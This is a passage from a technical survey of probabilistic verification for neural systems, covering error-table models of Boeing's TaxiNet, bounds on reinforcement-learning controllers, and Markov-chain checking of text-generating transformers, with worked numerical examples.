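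Suppose the aircraft is centred and heading straight, so it should go straight. If the position estimate were always correct, the heading table alone would give the probability of each action: 0.675 for going straight, 0.304 for turning right to correct a mistakenly estimated left heading, and 0.021 for turning left. But TaxiNet sometimes places a centred aircraft too far to the right, which makes left turns more likely. To include these errors, we multiply the probabilities from the two tables for each pair of estimates and add the products that lead to the same action. With the code in the extended version of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), this gives about 0.61 for going straight, 0.12 for turning left and 0.27 for turning right. The aircraft therefore makes an unnecessary turn on its first move with probability 0.39.

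Boeing specified two requirements, that the aircraft never leave the taxiway and never turn so far that it becomes hard to manoeuvre. In PCTL, the corresponding questions are

P=? [ F |cte| > 8 m ]

P=? [ F |he| > 35° ]

where cte is the cross-track error and he the heading error. The formulas set no time limit, so the model itself stops after N steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because a separate planning system sets a series of waypoints, and the controller only has to steer from one to the next.

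PRISM answered such questions in less than a tenth of a second, even for N = 30. The researchers published the answers as graphs. Working through their code step by step for an aircraft that starts centred and straight gives these approximate values, with and without a safeguard that the next paragraphs describe:

| Horizon | Leaves taxiway | Same, with guard | Turns too far | Same, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
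| N = 4 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| N = 30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

No airport would accept an aircraft that leaves the taxiway in one run out of five, but Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Boeing began retraining TaxiNet in response to the tables.

### A guard that rejects suspicious photographs

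The guard checks each photograph before the controller uses the estimates. The researchers looked for activation patterns that tend to accompany estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One resulting rule consists of eight inequalities on the activations of seven neurons. Evaluating it is quick and doesn't require knowing what the neurons respond to.

If a photograph matches such a rule, the system takes another one. After M rejections in a row, it stops and hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. The researchers computed new tables from these images alone. TaxiNet is more accurate on them, so the probabilities of error fall by between a third and slightly over a half.

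Păsăreanu and colleagues also report that the system would very rarely have to stop. But in their model, each photograph independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.006. If darkness or dirt on the lens causes a rejection, the next photograph will probably fail the check too, and the system will stop far more often than the model predicts.

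### Confidence intervals, and errors that never occurred

The probabilities in the tables are estimates from samples, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the results with a tool called FACT. They replaced each estimated probability with an unknown, which turns the probability of leaving the taxiway into a formula. FACT uses the image counts to calculate an interval for the formula's value at a chosen confidence level. At N = 4, the intervals stay below about 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for turning too far, and the guard makes them narrower. The formula grows with every step, and FACT did not finish within two hours beyond N = 4, so there is no interval for the horizon of 30, where the estimated risk is more than ten times higher.

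The calculation also leaves out every error that did not occur in the test images. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right, so FACT treats this error as impossible. This error would be one of the most dangerous, because the controller would turn the aircraft even further left to correct the supposed right heading.

How common could the error be without showing up? If it has probability p for each image, the chance of not seeing it in 2,101 independent images is (1 − p)²¹⁰¹. This falls to 5% when

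p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2101) ≈ 0.0014

With 95% confidence, then, we can say only that the error rate is below about 0.14%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at 3/n after n trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At a rate of 0.14%, an aircraft that kept a left heading for 30 photographs would have a 4% chance of at least one such error. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million images without a failure.

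Păsăreanu and colleagues call their table a conservative abstraction that maps each state to every possible estimate. But as long as its zeros come from counting, the table may leave out possible estimates, because an error that was never counted could still occur. They note that a formal proof could establish that such errors never happen, but the proof would need the missing description of the camera's photographs.

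### What the tables assume about the next photograph

The researchers explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from the same distribution as the photographs the aircraft will take, and that this distribution does not change over time. If many of the images come from the same few drives, they resemble each other and are not independent, so the 11,108 images may contain only as much information as a much smaller independent sample.

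The Markov chain is also accurate only if errors are independent from one photograph to the next. In the model, the network misclassifies a straight heading as left three times in a row with probability 0.304³, or about 0.03. But if a long shadow causes the error, the shadow will still be there in the next photograph, and the true probability could be close to 0.3. The table would be the same in both cases, because it records how often errors occur but not how they cluster. Leaving the taxiway takes several wrong turns, so the result depends heavily on clustering.

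Like the cells in the chains built from recurrent networks, the bands combine cases that behave differently. An aircraft pointing 11 degrees left still counts as straight, but TaxiNet, whose heading estimates are off by 7.9 degrees on average, will probably report it as left more often than it would one pointing straight ahead. An aircraft near the edge of a band tends to stay there for a while, which also makes errors cluster.

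The model draws position and heading errors independently of each other. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this to keep the chain simple, but they mention that a table for pairs of position and heading would be more precise.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) tabulates TaxiNet's estimates of position and heading together, with one table for bright images and one for dark ones. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft was centred and heading straight, TaxiNet reported it as centred and heading left in 621 and got both position and heading right in 499.

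Their counts also show that position and heading errors are not independent. When the aircraft was heading straight in the band just left of centre, TaxiNet wrongly placed it in the centre in 87 bright images, and in 42 of those (48%) it also got the heading wrong. Across all bright images, it got the heading wrong in only 9%. Ignoring this connection does not necessarily make the aircraft look safer than it is. In 765 dark images of an aircraft heading straight in the same band, TaxiNet reported it as centred and heading left. The controller would respond by turning right, which is correct for an aircraft left of the line.

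Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of reaching an error state within 40 steps, split into two 20-step scenarios with constant lighting. The aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and the figures are for the worst start that meets this condition.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
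| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark throughout | 0.551 |
| one table for all images | 0.307 |

The last row gives the figure a verifier would get without separating bright images from dark ones. It is a reasonable average. TaxiNet's accuracies on bright, dark and all images imply that about 43% of the images are bright, and if 43% of runs took place in bright light and the rest in the dark, about 33% of all runs would end in an error. But the last row's figure is ten times too high for an aircraft in daylight and only a little more than half the true value for one in the dark.

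For lighting that changes unpredictably, Watson and colleagues proved a rule that does not require knowing the order of the scenarios. They look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible states, with two properties. If φ holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error during it is at most ε, whichever scenario it is. And if no error occurs, φ holds again at the end. The aircraft then gets through each scenario with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most

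1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios alone, they found such a condition with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the published example has ε = 0.306. This limits the risk over five scenarios to 84%, a valid bound but too high to be useful.

Separate tables also leave fewer images for each row. Five positions, three headings and two kinds of lighting make 30 rows, with an average of 370 images each. By the rule of three, an error that never occurs in 370 images could still have a rate of 0.8%. Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In a second case study, on a simulated racing car, they proved an error probability of exactly zero for any number of straight track segments, but to do so they treated any misreading absent from about 1,000 simulated observations per state as impossible. They advise caution about their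 error probabilities because the models are so simplified, and they leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work.

### Checking whether the table still applies

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address both the sampling error and the possibility that the environment has changed. They tested their method on two simulated systems instead of TaxiNet. In one, an agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In the other, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates the car's position from noisy images.

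Peper and colleagues replace each probability in the table with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a conservative confidence interval for a proportion. For TaxiNet's 4,748 correct reports out of 7,035, the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.69. This produces an interval MDP, in which the model checker uses the least favourable probabilities within the intervals at every step. This approach avoids FACT's growing formulas, so they could use horizons of 100 and 200 steps.

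The researchers prove that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a confidence of at least 1 − α. For the agent, with α = 0.05, the lower limit on this probability was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where it started. The agent succeeded in all of its several thousand test runs, so the limit was correct but far from tight. For the car, the limit was 0.9991 from two starting points, both only a few steps from the goal with the car already near top speed. In a separate test with the agent, halving the bands' width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the limit from 0.036 to 0.9998.

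The published algorithm does not quite provide the first layer. It adjusts α for the number of possible estimates in each state but not for the number of states. The proof requires the intervals to be right in all 576 states of the agent's model. If each state's intervals have a 5% chance of missing a true probability, they could be wrong in about 29 states on average. Dividing α by the number of states would correct this and widen the intervals only moderately. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data. With 200 samples per state, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of an estimate that never occurred. Adding an interval from zero to that limit would be easy, but it would lower the safety figures.

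The more original part of the method checks whether the intervals still hold in a new environment. Peper and colleagues collect new data there, treat all possible error rates as equally likely at the start, and use Bayes' theorem to calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. For four data sets from the original environment, the typical confidence that the intervals held was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten other environments, where they shifted the agent's estimates by a constant amount, its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 51%, and the confidence was 0.0000 in all ten.

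This is a useful alarm, and something similar would probably have revealed the difference between TaxiNet's bright and dark images. But Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether the model still applied, and those are the shifts people are likely to overlook. They also chose the median over the states as the typical confidence because states with little data get very low values, but up to half of the states can fall below it. Their theorem about new environments requires confidence in the whole model, which cannot exceed the confidence in its worst state.

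### Replacing only the camera

All of these models still sample the error anew for each photograph. Intervals let the error rate vary between photographs, but only within narrow limits. If a shadow has just made a straight heading look like a left one, the probability of the same error in the next photograph may be close to 1, far outside any such interval around 0.304.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, avoid this assumption by keeping the network and replacing only the camera. They train an image generator to produce a picture from the true position and heading and a few physical quantities such as lighting. A verifier then uses the network's weights to bound its outputs for every picture the generator can produce when these quantities stay within fixed ranges. The bound holds for the worst picture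 at every step, so it covers bad conditions whether they last for one picture or the whole run. The method gives a yes or no for each set of starting states, without probabilities.

For aircraft taxiing, they measured only how closely the generated pictures resembled the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical, their generator scored 0.904, compared with 0.849 for an earlier one of the same size. They ran the verifier on a car that has to brake for an obstacle, dividing its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an earlier generator of greyscale pictures, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

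The difficulty now lies in the images rather than the error rates. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that a generator matches the camera it replaces. If the generator never produces glare from a low sun on a wet taxiway, the proof does not cover that case. Unlike a table of error rates, the proof also does not indicate how often such images will occur.

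## Neural controllers bounded by interval Markov decision processes

The taxiing models relied on measured error rates because nobody could calculate what TaxiNet would output at a given position. Many controllers, however, read only a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, so a program can calculate their decisions from the weights. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses this to bound the probability that a neural controller fails within a given number of steps. Its abstraction is built without sampling and covers everything the modelled controller can do.

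Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network chooses actions in a simulated environment, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the rewards it collects. Researchers call the trained network a policy because it picks an action for every state.

### From the weights to an MDP

Bacci and Parker combine the policy with an environment model and a fault model. The environment model is deterministic and gives the next state for every state and action. The fault model gives the probabilities of what happens when the controller attempts an action. In their experiments, actions are "sticky", meaning that the system carries out the chosen action twice in one step with probability 0.2.

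For a single starting state, a computer could follow every combination of faults, at most 128 paths over seven steps, and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure. But there are infinitely many starting states, so the program works with regions. Each region is a box that gives a range for every state variable, such as a position between 3 and 4 metres and a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second.

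The program must find which actions the network can choose in a box. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a particular action and positive where it picks another. It bounds this output over the whole box, using linear bounds on the ReLU units like those in the ACAS Xu verifiers. If the upper bound is negative, the network always picks that action in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, the program halves the box across its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

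Boxes cannot exactly follow a slanted boundary between two actions, so the program stops splitting them at a chosen precision. This can leave thin slivers where it has not determined the network's action. The published algorithm lists only the boxes where it has determined the action. The bound is sound only if the model also includes the slivers, with a choice for each action the network might take in them.

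Once the program has determined the action for each part of a box, it uses interval arithmetic to calculate where that part can go. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the box above leads to positions between 3.1 and 4.2 metres. With sticky actions, each part leads to two new boxes, one with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. The program repeats this process for the new boxes until it reaches the required number of steps. If any point of a box is a failure state, the whole box counts as a failure.

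The result is a Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are boxes. The model does not record where in a box the real system is, so at every step an imaginary adversary chooses one of the box's parts. PRISM then computes the highest probability of failure the adversary can achieve.

### A cart on a short track

Suppose a cart moves along a track 3.5 metres long and fails if it runs off either end. The network moves it right from positions below 2 metres and left from all others. A move covers 1 metre, or 2 metres if the action sticks. We divide the track into a left region, from 0 up to 2 metres, and a right region, from 2 to 3.5.

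From the left region, a normal move leads to positions between 1 and 3 metres and a sticky one to positions between 2 and 4. The range from 2 to 4 extends past the end of the track, so it counts as a failure, and the bound after one step is 0.2. The range from 1 to 3 has two parts. Below 2 metres, the network moves right again, and another sticky move could take the cart off the track. From 2 metres upwards, it moves left and cannot fail on the next step. The adversary picks the part below 2 metres, so the bound after two steps is

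0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

The table compares this with the actual risk from each starting position.

| Start (metres) | Risk within 2 steps | Risk within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Bound for the whole left region | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The bound is sound because the adversary can always pick the part that contains the real cart. Under this strategy, the actions and fault probabilities match those of the real controller, and each new region contains the cart's new position. Whenever the cart fails, the region around it also counts as a failure. The failure probability under this strategy is therefore at least as high as the cart's, and the adversary's best strategy cannot give a lower one. Bacci and Parker prove the general result this way, by induction on the number of steps.

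The bound is too high because the adversary can combine accidents that never happen to the same cart. A cart can run off on the first move only if it starts above 1.5 metres, and on the second only if it starts between 0.5 and 1 metre. Half of the starting positions in the region are safe, but the bound for them is 0.58 after seven steps and approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

Four regions of half a metre each would give exactly the risks in the table. If the whole track were a single region, with no information about where the network turns back, the bound would be 1 after one step, because any move might pass one of the ends.

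### Seven steps of pendulum and cartpole

Bacci and Parker tested their method, MOSAIC, on two standard control problems. In one, the controller keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. In the other, cartpole, it balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart. They trained the controllers themselves, and each had three hidden layers of 64 units.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
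| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Steps covered | 7 | 7 |
| States in the MDP | 160,000, rising to 225,000 with refinement | up to 75,000 |
| Running time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

Bacci and Parker published the bounds as maps of the starting states. For the pendulum, the bound was zero in part of the map. Refinement enlarged this part by splitting starting regions with high bounds and rebuilding the model from the smaller pieces. For cartpole, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the starting region. Where the bound was high, the maps don't show whether the controller was poor or the regions were too coarse. A lower bound would help to distinguish the two, but they left that to future work.

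The guarantee covers only seven steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000. In the standard cartpole simulation a step is 0.02 seconds, so seven steps last 0.14 seconds. A controller that slowly let the cart drift off the track would still pass verification over that period.

Finding the network's actions exactly is slow even without a time horizon. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare ways of finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For a network in the VCAS task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sound approximation found 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Errors like these would undermine a bound such as MOSAIC's, because the adversary could lack a choice that the real controller makes.

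### Controllers that choose at random

MOSAIC requires a controller that always takes the same action in the same state. Other policies assign each action a probability and sample from them. These probabilities usually change continuously from state to state, so splitting the states into smaller regions doesn't make them constant within a region. The same researchers therefore used interval MDPs in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the adversary also chooses each probability from a range.

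Suppose that in some region the network moves right with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise left. If the bound on later failure is 0.1 after a move to the right and 0.02 after a move to the left, the adversary picks 0.8, and the bound for the region is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084

The intervals here come from the network's weights and hold for every state in the region, whereas Peper and colleagues had to estimate theirs from samples.

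The bound also depended heavily on the regions used in the experiments. For a controller meant to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the bound was 0.63 with rectangular regions that the program merged to save work. Without merging, it was 0.006, and with octagons, which fit slanted boundaries better, it was 0.0. Almost all of the 0.63 was therefore due to the abstraction. The other two problems, a cruise control and a pendulum, had horizons of seven and six steps.

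Another solution is to design the network around the regions. Yang (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, divides the states into small units before training and trains the network on them. A program can then get the action probabilities for a whole unit by running the network once, and reuse the units when it builds the MDP. This gave tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method. However, the method cannot verify a controller already trained in the usual way.

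### Bounds without a time limit

MOSAIC produces new boxes at every step, so its model grows with the horizon. Policy predicate abstraction avoids this by using a fixed set of regions. A predicate is a linear condition on the state, such as x + y ≤ 1, and a region is the set of all states that satisfy the same predicates. Since the system can return to a region, the model can contain loops, and a model checker can calculate the probability that the system ever fails.

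*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presents a way to choose the predicates automatically for systems without probabilities. One advantage is that the solver only has to reason about the network for one step between regions at a time, never for a whole run. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the approach to systems with probabilities. The adversary also makes any choices in the environment that neither the network nor chance determines.

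The program starts with a single predicate that separates unsafe states from all others. It adds a transition to the model if the solver finds at least one state in the region where the network would choose the action and the action would have that effect. The policy is safe if the highest probability of failure in the model is within the required limit.

If the probability is above the limit, the program collects the most probable paths to failure until their combined probability exceeds the limit. It then checks that the system can follow each path, that the network would choose the actions along it, and that the paths can all start from the same state. The two accidents in the cart example would fail the last check, since one needs a start such as 1.7 metres and the other a start such as 0.8. The program would then add a predicate that separates these two positions and rebuild the model.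 If the paths pass every check, the policy is unsafe, and their combined probability is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. The number of states is finite, so the procedure always ends in principle.

Vinzent and colleagues ran the program on 32 combinations of problem and policy, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In the blocks problems, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and the policy fails if too many lie there. In the transport problem, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. These are some of the results for policies without a filter that removes impossible actions:

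| Problem | Units per layer | Worst-case probability of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |

The program finished in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these it proved that the worst-case probability of failure is at least 0.95, and in the other six the probability lies between 0.17 and 0.41. In 13 of the 16 unfinished cases, the upper bound on this probability was still 1. The method has therefore been much better at proving policies unsafe than at proving them safe, although the benchmarks deliberately include accidents that endanger safety.

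The running times are long partly because a high probability of failure may be spread across many improbable paths. In eight cases, the program had to collect more than 10,000 of them. Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the network in the input languages of five general-purpose model checkers, which did far worse. Only Storm solved any case, and it took 180 seconds on the one it solved, compared with less than 80 seconds for the specialised program.

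### Running the network instead

Deep statistical model checking dispenses with the abstraction. The analyst still writes an MDP of the environment, but lets the actual network make every decision. A program simulates the resulting Markov chain many times and counts the failures. By a standard formula, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence:

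ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The size of the network and the number of states don't appear in the formula. The samples are also independent, unlike photographs of a taxiway, because the computer draws the random events itself.

Researchers have tried this on Racetrack, in which a network steers a car across a grid and each attempt to accelerate fails with probability 0.2. Their runs could last 10,000 steps, on maps with up to about 150 million states. They estimated the risk separately for each starting cell, which revealed faults that the usual training statistics did not show. On one map, 20,000 extra rounds of training slightly raised the average reward, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25.

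Each estimate applies to one starting state, whereas a bound on a region applies to every state in it. Simulating the cart from 0.3 metres would give a risk of zero but no information about the risk from 0.8 metres. Drawing the start at random from the left region would give an average risk of about 0.25 for seven steps, which is wrong for every individual start. Rare failures are also hard to measure, because the rule of three applies to simulated runs as it does to test images. If the environment contains choices without probabilities, such as an opponent's behaviour, the analyst has to pick a rule for them before simulating, so the estimate does not cover the worst case.

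A sound bound is clearly preferable when there are few state variables and the horizon is short, because it holds for every initial state and has no sampling error. For longer runs, simulation often gives a useful estimate where the bound would be close to 1.

### What the bound assumes about the world

Bacci and Parker assume that the environment model is known. If the model is wrong, even a proven bound of zero can be wrong. In the cart example, a cart that starts at 0.3 metres has zero probability of failing within two steps under the model. If real moves are 10% longer than in the model, 1.1 metres instead of 1, a normal move takes the cart to 1.4 metres, and a sticky one takes it from there to 3.6, off the end of the track. The real probability of failing within two steps is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, although the proof contains no mistake.

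A verifier can allow for such errors by enlarging every new region by the largest error that could occur. Akinwande and colleagues include a set of such disturbances in their general formulation. Enlarging the regions loosens the bound. If a move can be off by 0.1 metres either way, a region grows 0.2 metres wider at every step, which adds 1.4 metres after seven steps on a 3.5-metre track. Someone also has to establish the largest possible error, usually by measurement.

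The fault model needs similar support, because an overheated motor may stick repeatedly, just as a long shadow may mislead TaxiNet in several photographs in a row. The analysis also requires the network to receive the true state, but real controllers get their position and speed from sensors. A verifier can include sensor error by checking which actions the network might choose for every reading within the sensor's tolerance, but this again enlarges the regions. Marzari and colleagues list uncertainty about the environment among the field's open problems, since most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. They consider it unsettled whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to the policy in one environment, or to a set of possible environments.

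### Why camera images are different

The construction requires the set of all inputs the network could receive in a region. For a controller that reads position and speed, the region itself provides this set. With photographs, the verifier faces the same obstacle as with TaxiNet, because no equation connects a physical state to an image, as Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*.

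The verifier could instead place a box around the pixel values, but splitting that box would be infeasible. Halving every side of a cartpole region gives 16 smaller boxes, while halving the range of each colour value in a TaxiNet photograph gives 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. Most of these boxes would contain only noise that no camera could produce, and the adversary could choose that noise as input.

Geng and colleagues replace the camera with a network that draws one picture for each state, so the verifier can go back to splitting the state space. The pictures still loosen the bounds at every step, and splitting the longest side of a region is no longer a good rule, because a small change in one variable may alter the picture more than a large change in another. For a version of cartpole with a camera, their program instead splits along the variable that most changes the controller's actions. This left 8.18%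 of starting states without a verdict, compared with 21.88% when the program halved every side. On a braking problem with colour images, Akinwande and colleagues reached a verdict for over 80% of the state space with their own picture generator, though neither method gives probabilities.

Geng and colleagues train their image-generating network to minimise the average difference between the controller's reactions to a generated image and to the real one. A proof about the real system would need a limit on the largest difference in any state, because a single large error could take the aircraft or car outside the verified regions.

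## Text-generating transformers unrolled into Markov chains

A camera-based controller is hard to verify because its next input comes from the outside world, whereas a text generator produces most of its own input. It adds each token it writes to the prompt and uses the extended text to choose the next token. For a given prompt, what it might write depends only on the network, so a verifier doesn't need to model the surroundings. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses this to turn text generators into Markov chains whose probabilities come directly from the network.

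### Prefixes as states

At each step, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token with these probabilities. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A transformer's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A Markov chain can represent this product as a path whose states are prefixes, the possible beginnings of the output. Each transition adds one token, with the probability the network gives that token. The Markov assumption holds exactly because the network's only inputs are the prompt, which stays fixed, and the current prefix. Chains built from hidden states can violate this assumption by grouping different histories into one state, which can't happen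 here because every history has its own state. The transition probabilities come directly from the network, so they don't have to be estimated from samples.

The drawback is the size of the chain. The smaller of the two models that Spieker and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of only 53 tokens, but there are 53²⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁴, ways to fill 20 positions. For the larger model, with about 2,700 tokens, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁸. Because the text only gets longer, the chain never returns to an earlier state and has the shape of a tree. PRISM can easily check a tree in a single pass from the ends of the branches back to the root, but building the tree is infeasible.

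The chain also depends on how the software picks tokens. Many systems divide the network's scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 favours the most probable tokens even more, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which reduces the tree to a single branch. A result for one of these rules does not apply to the others.

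### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Spieker and colleagues keep a token only if its probability is at least 0.5%. They send the rest to a "low probability" state that the chain never leaves. A branch also ends there once its total probability falls below 0.01%. Other end states collect complete outputs, outputs that break the grammar of the output language, and outputs still unfinished after 20 tokens.

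The kept probabilities stay as they are, without rescaling, so each kept output is exactly as probable in the chain as in the model. This abstraction cuts the original short and records how much probability is missing. If M is the model, D the pruned chain and φ a requirement on complete outputs, then

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(unfinished)

The lower bound holds because every complete output in the chain is an output of the model with the same probability. The upper bound holds because any model output that satisfies φ is either in the chain or was cut off by pruning, which moved its probability into one of the end states. The upper bound therefore counts everything in the "low probability" and "unfinished" states as if it would have satisfied φ. It excludes outputs with broken grammar, because no further tokens can repair them.

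Suppose a planner writes two manufacturing operations, each either "mill" or "grind". Grinding is a finishing step, so a plan is out of order if it puts "grind" before "mill". The planner writes "mill" first with probability 0.96. After "mill" it writes "grind" with probability 0.975, and after "grind" it writes "mill" with probability 0.75. We cut every token with a probability below 0.05.

| Plan | Probability | In order? | In the pruned chain? |
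|---|---|---|---|
| mill, grind | 0.936 | yes | yes |
| mill, mill | 0.024 | yes | no, cut at the second token |
| grind, mill | 0.030 | no | no, cut at the first token |
| grind, grind | 0.010 | yes | no, cut at the first token |

The pruned chain contains one plan, and the remaining 0.064 of the probability is in the "low probability" state. By the theorem, the planner writes a plan that is in order with a probability between 0.936 and 1. The true figure is 0.97. For a plan that is out of order, the chain gives a probability of zero, although the true figure is 0.03. The zero is based only on the one plan we kept, and by the theorem the probability could be as high as 0.064.

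To narrow the range, the program goes back to the cuts that removed the most probability and expands them. In the example, it would first restore the two plans that start with "grind". The probability of a plan in order then lies between 0.946 and 0.97, and that of a plan out of order is at least 0.03. Spieker and colleagues adapted this from counterexample-guided refinement, but their program uses the missing probability instead of a counterexample to choose which cuts to expand.

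### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Their first model is a small version of the language model GPT-2, with four layers, that plans how to manufacture a part. It reads six features, such as the part's geometry and tolerance, and writes a sequence of operations. There are only 7,840 possible parts, each with a reference plan. The planner's developers released eight checkpoints, which they had trained on between 1% and 70% of the parts. Spieker and colleagues built a separate chain for every part in each checkpoint's test set, 37,554 chains in total. These are the results for seven of the checkpoints:

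| Share of parts in training | Test accuracy | Certified probability of a valid plan (average) | Parts certified to get a plan in order with probability 0.90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

"Valid" here means complete and well-formed. Test accuracy stays at 100% from the 15% checkpoint on because it depends only on the greedy output. The certified probability keeps rising because the models put more probability on that output.

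The 15% checkpoint's average probability of writing a valid plan lies between 0.907 and 1, because the chains leave the remaining 9.3% of the probability unclassified. For the 70% checkpoint, lowering the threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% on a sample of parts raised the certified probability only from 0.975 to 0.981. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.9% to valid alternative plans that are each very improbable. This is plausible, but the chains can't confirm it because they stop before those plans are complete.

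From 10% training onwards, the model checker also adds little to a simpler calculation. The chains have just one complete path on average, and the reference plan accounts for over 99.5% of the certified probability, so multiplying the token probabilities along the greedy plan would give almost the same figure. At 1% training, by contrast, the average chain has 934 states and about 65 paths. A factory that uses greedy decoding gets the same plan every time, so the missing probability matters only if the factory samples plans instead.

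The last column concerns a rule from manufacturing practice that a plan must begin with exactly one operation that shapes the part, followed by any number of operations that refine it, and then any finishing operations. From 10% training onwards, no kept path breaks this rule. As in the example, such a zero applies only to the kept paths, and for the 15% checkpoint the theorem still allows an average probability of up to 0.093 for plans out of order. Spieker and colleagues point out this limit for the ordering rule, but they call the zero probability of malformed plans "a verified property". The same limit applies there, because a malformed continuation with a probability below 0.5% also ends up in the "low probability" state.

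A violation that appears in the chain proves that the model can break the rule. For the 1% checkpoint, the program extracted the most probable plan that does so. This plan starts with the finishing operation "5-axis grinding" and has a probability of 0.35%. Greedy decoding never selects it, so no accuracy test would have found it.

Refinement helped only moderately. After five rounds on 50 parts per checkpoint, the median probability in the "low probability" state fell from 4.8% to 3.5% for the 30% checkpoint, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% checkpoint, where the model spreads its probability over too many plans.

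### Molecules that cannot exist

The second model is a version of GPT-2 with 87 million parameters, trained on a database of molecules. It generates molecules in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is "CCO". A SMILES string can be complete and still describe an impossible molecule, such as one with too many bonds on a carbon atom. Spieker and colleagues detected these with RDKit, a widely used chemistry program. They gave the model 200 short prompts such as "CC" and built a chain for each. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and building and checking one took about nine minutes.

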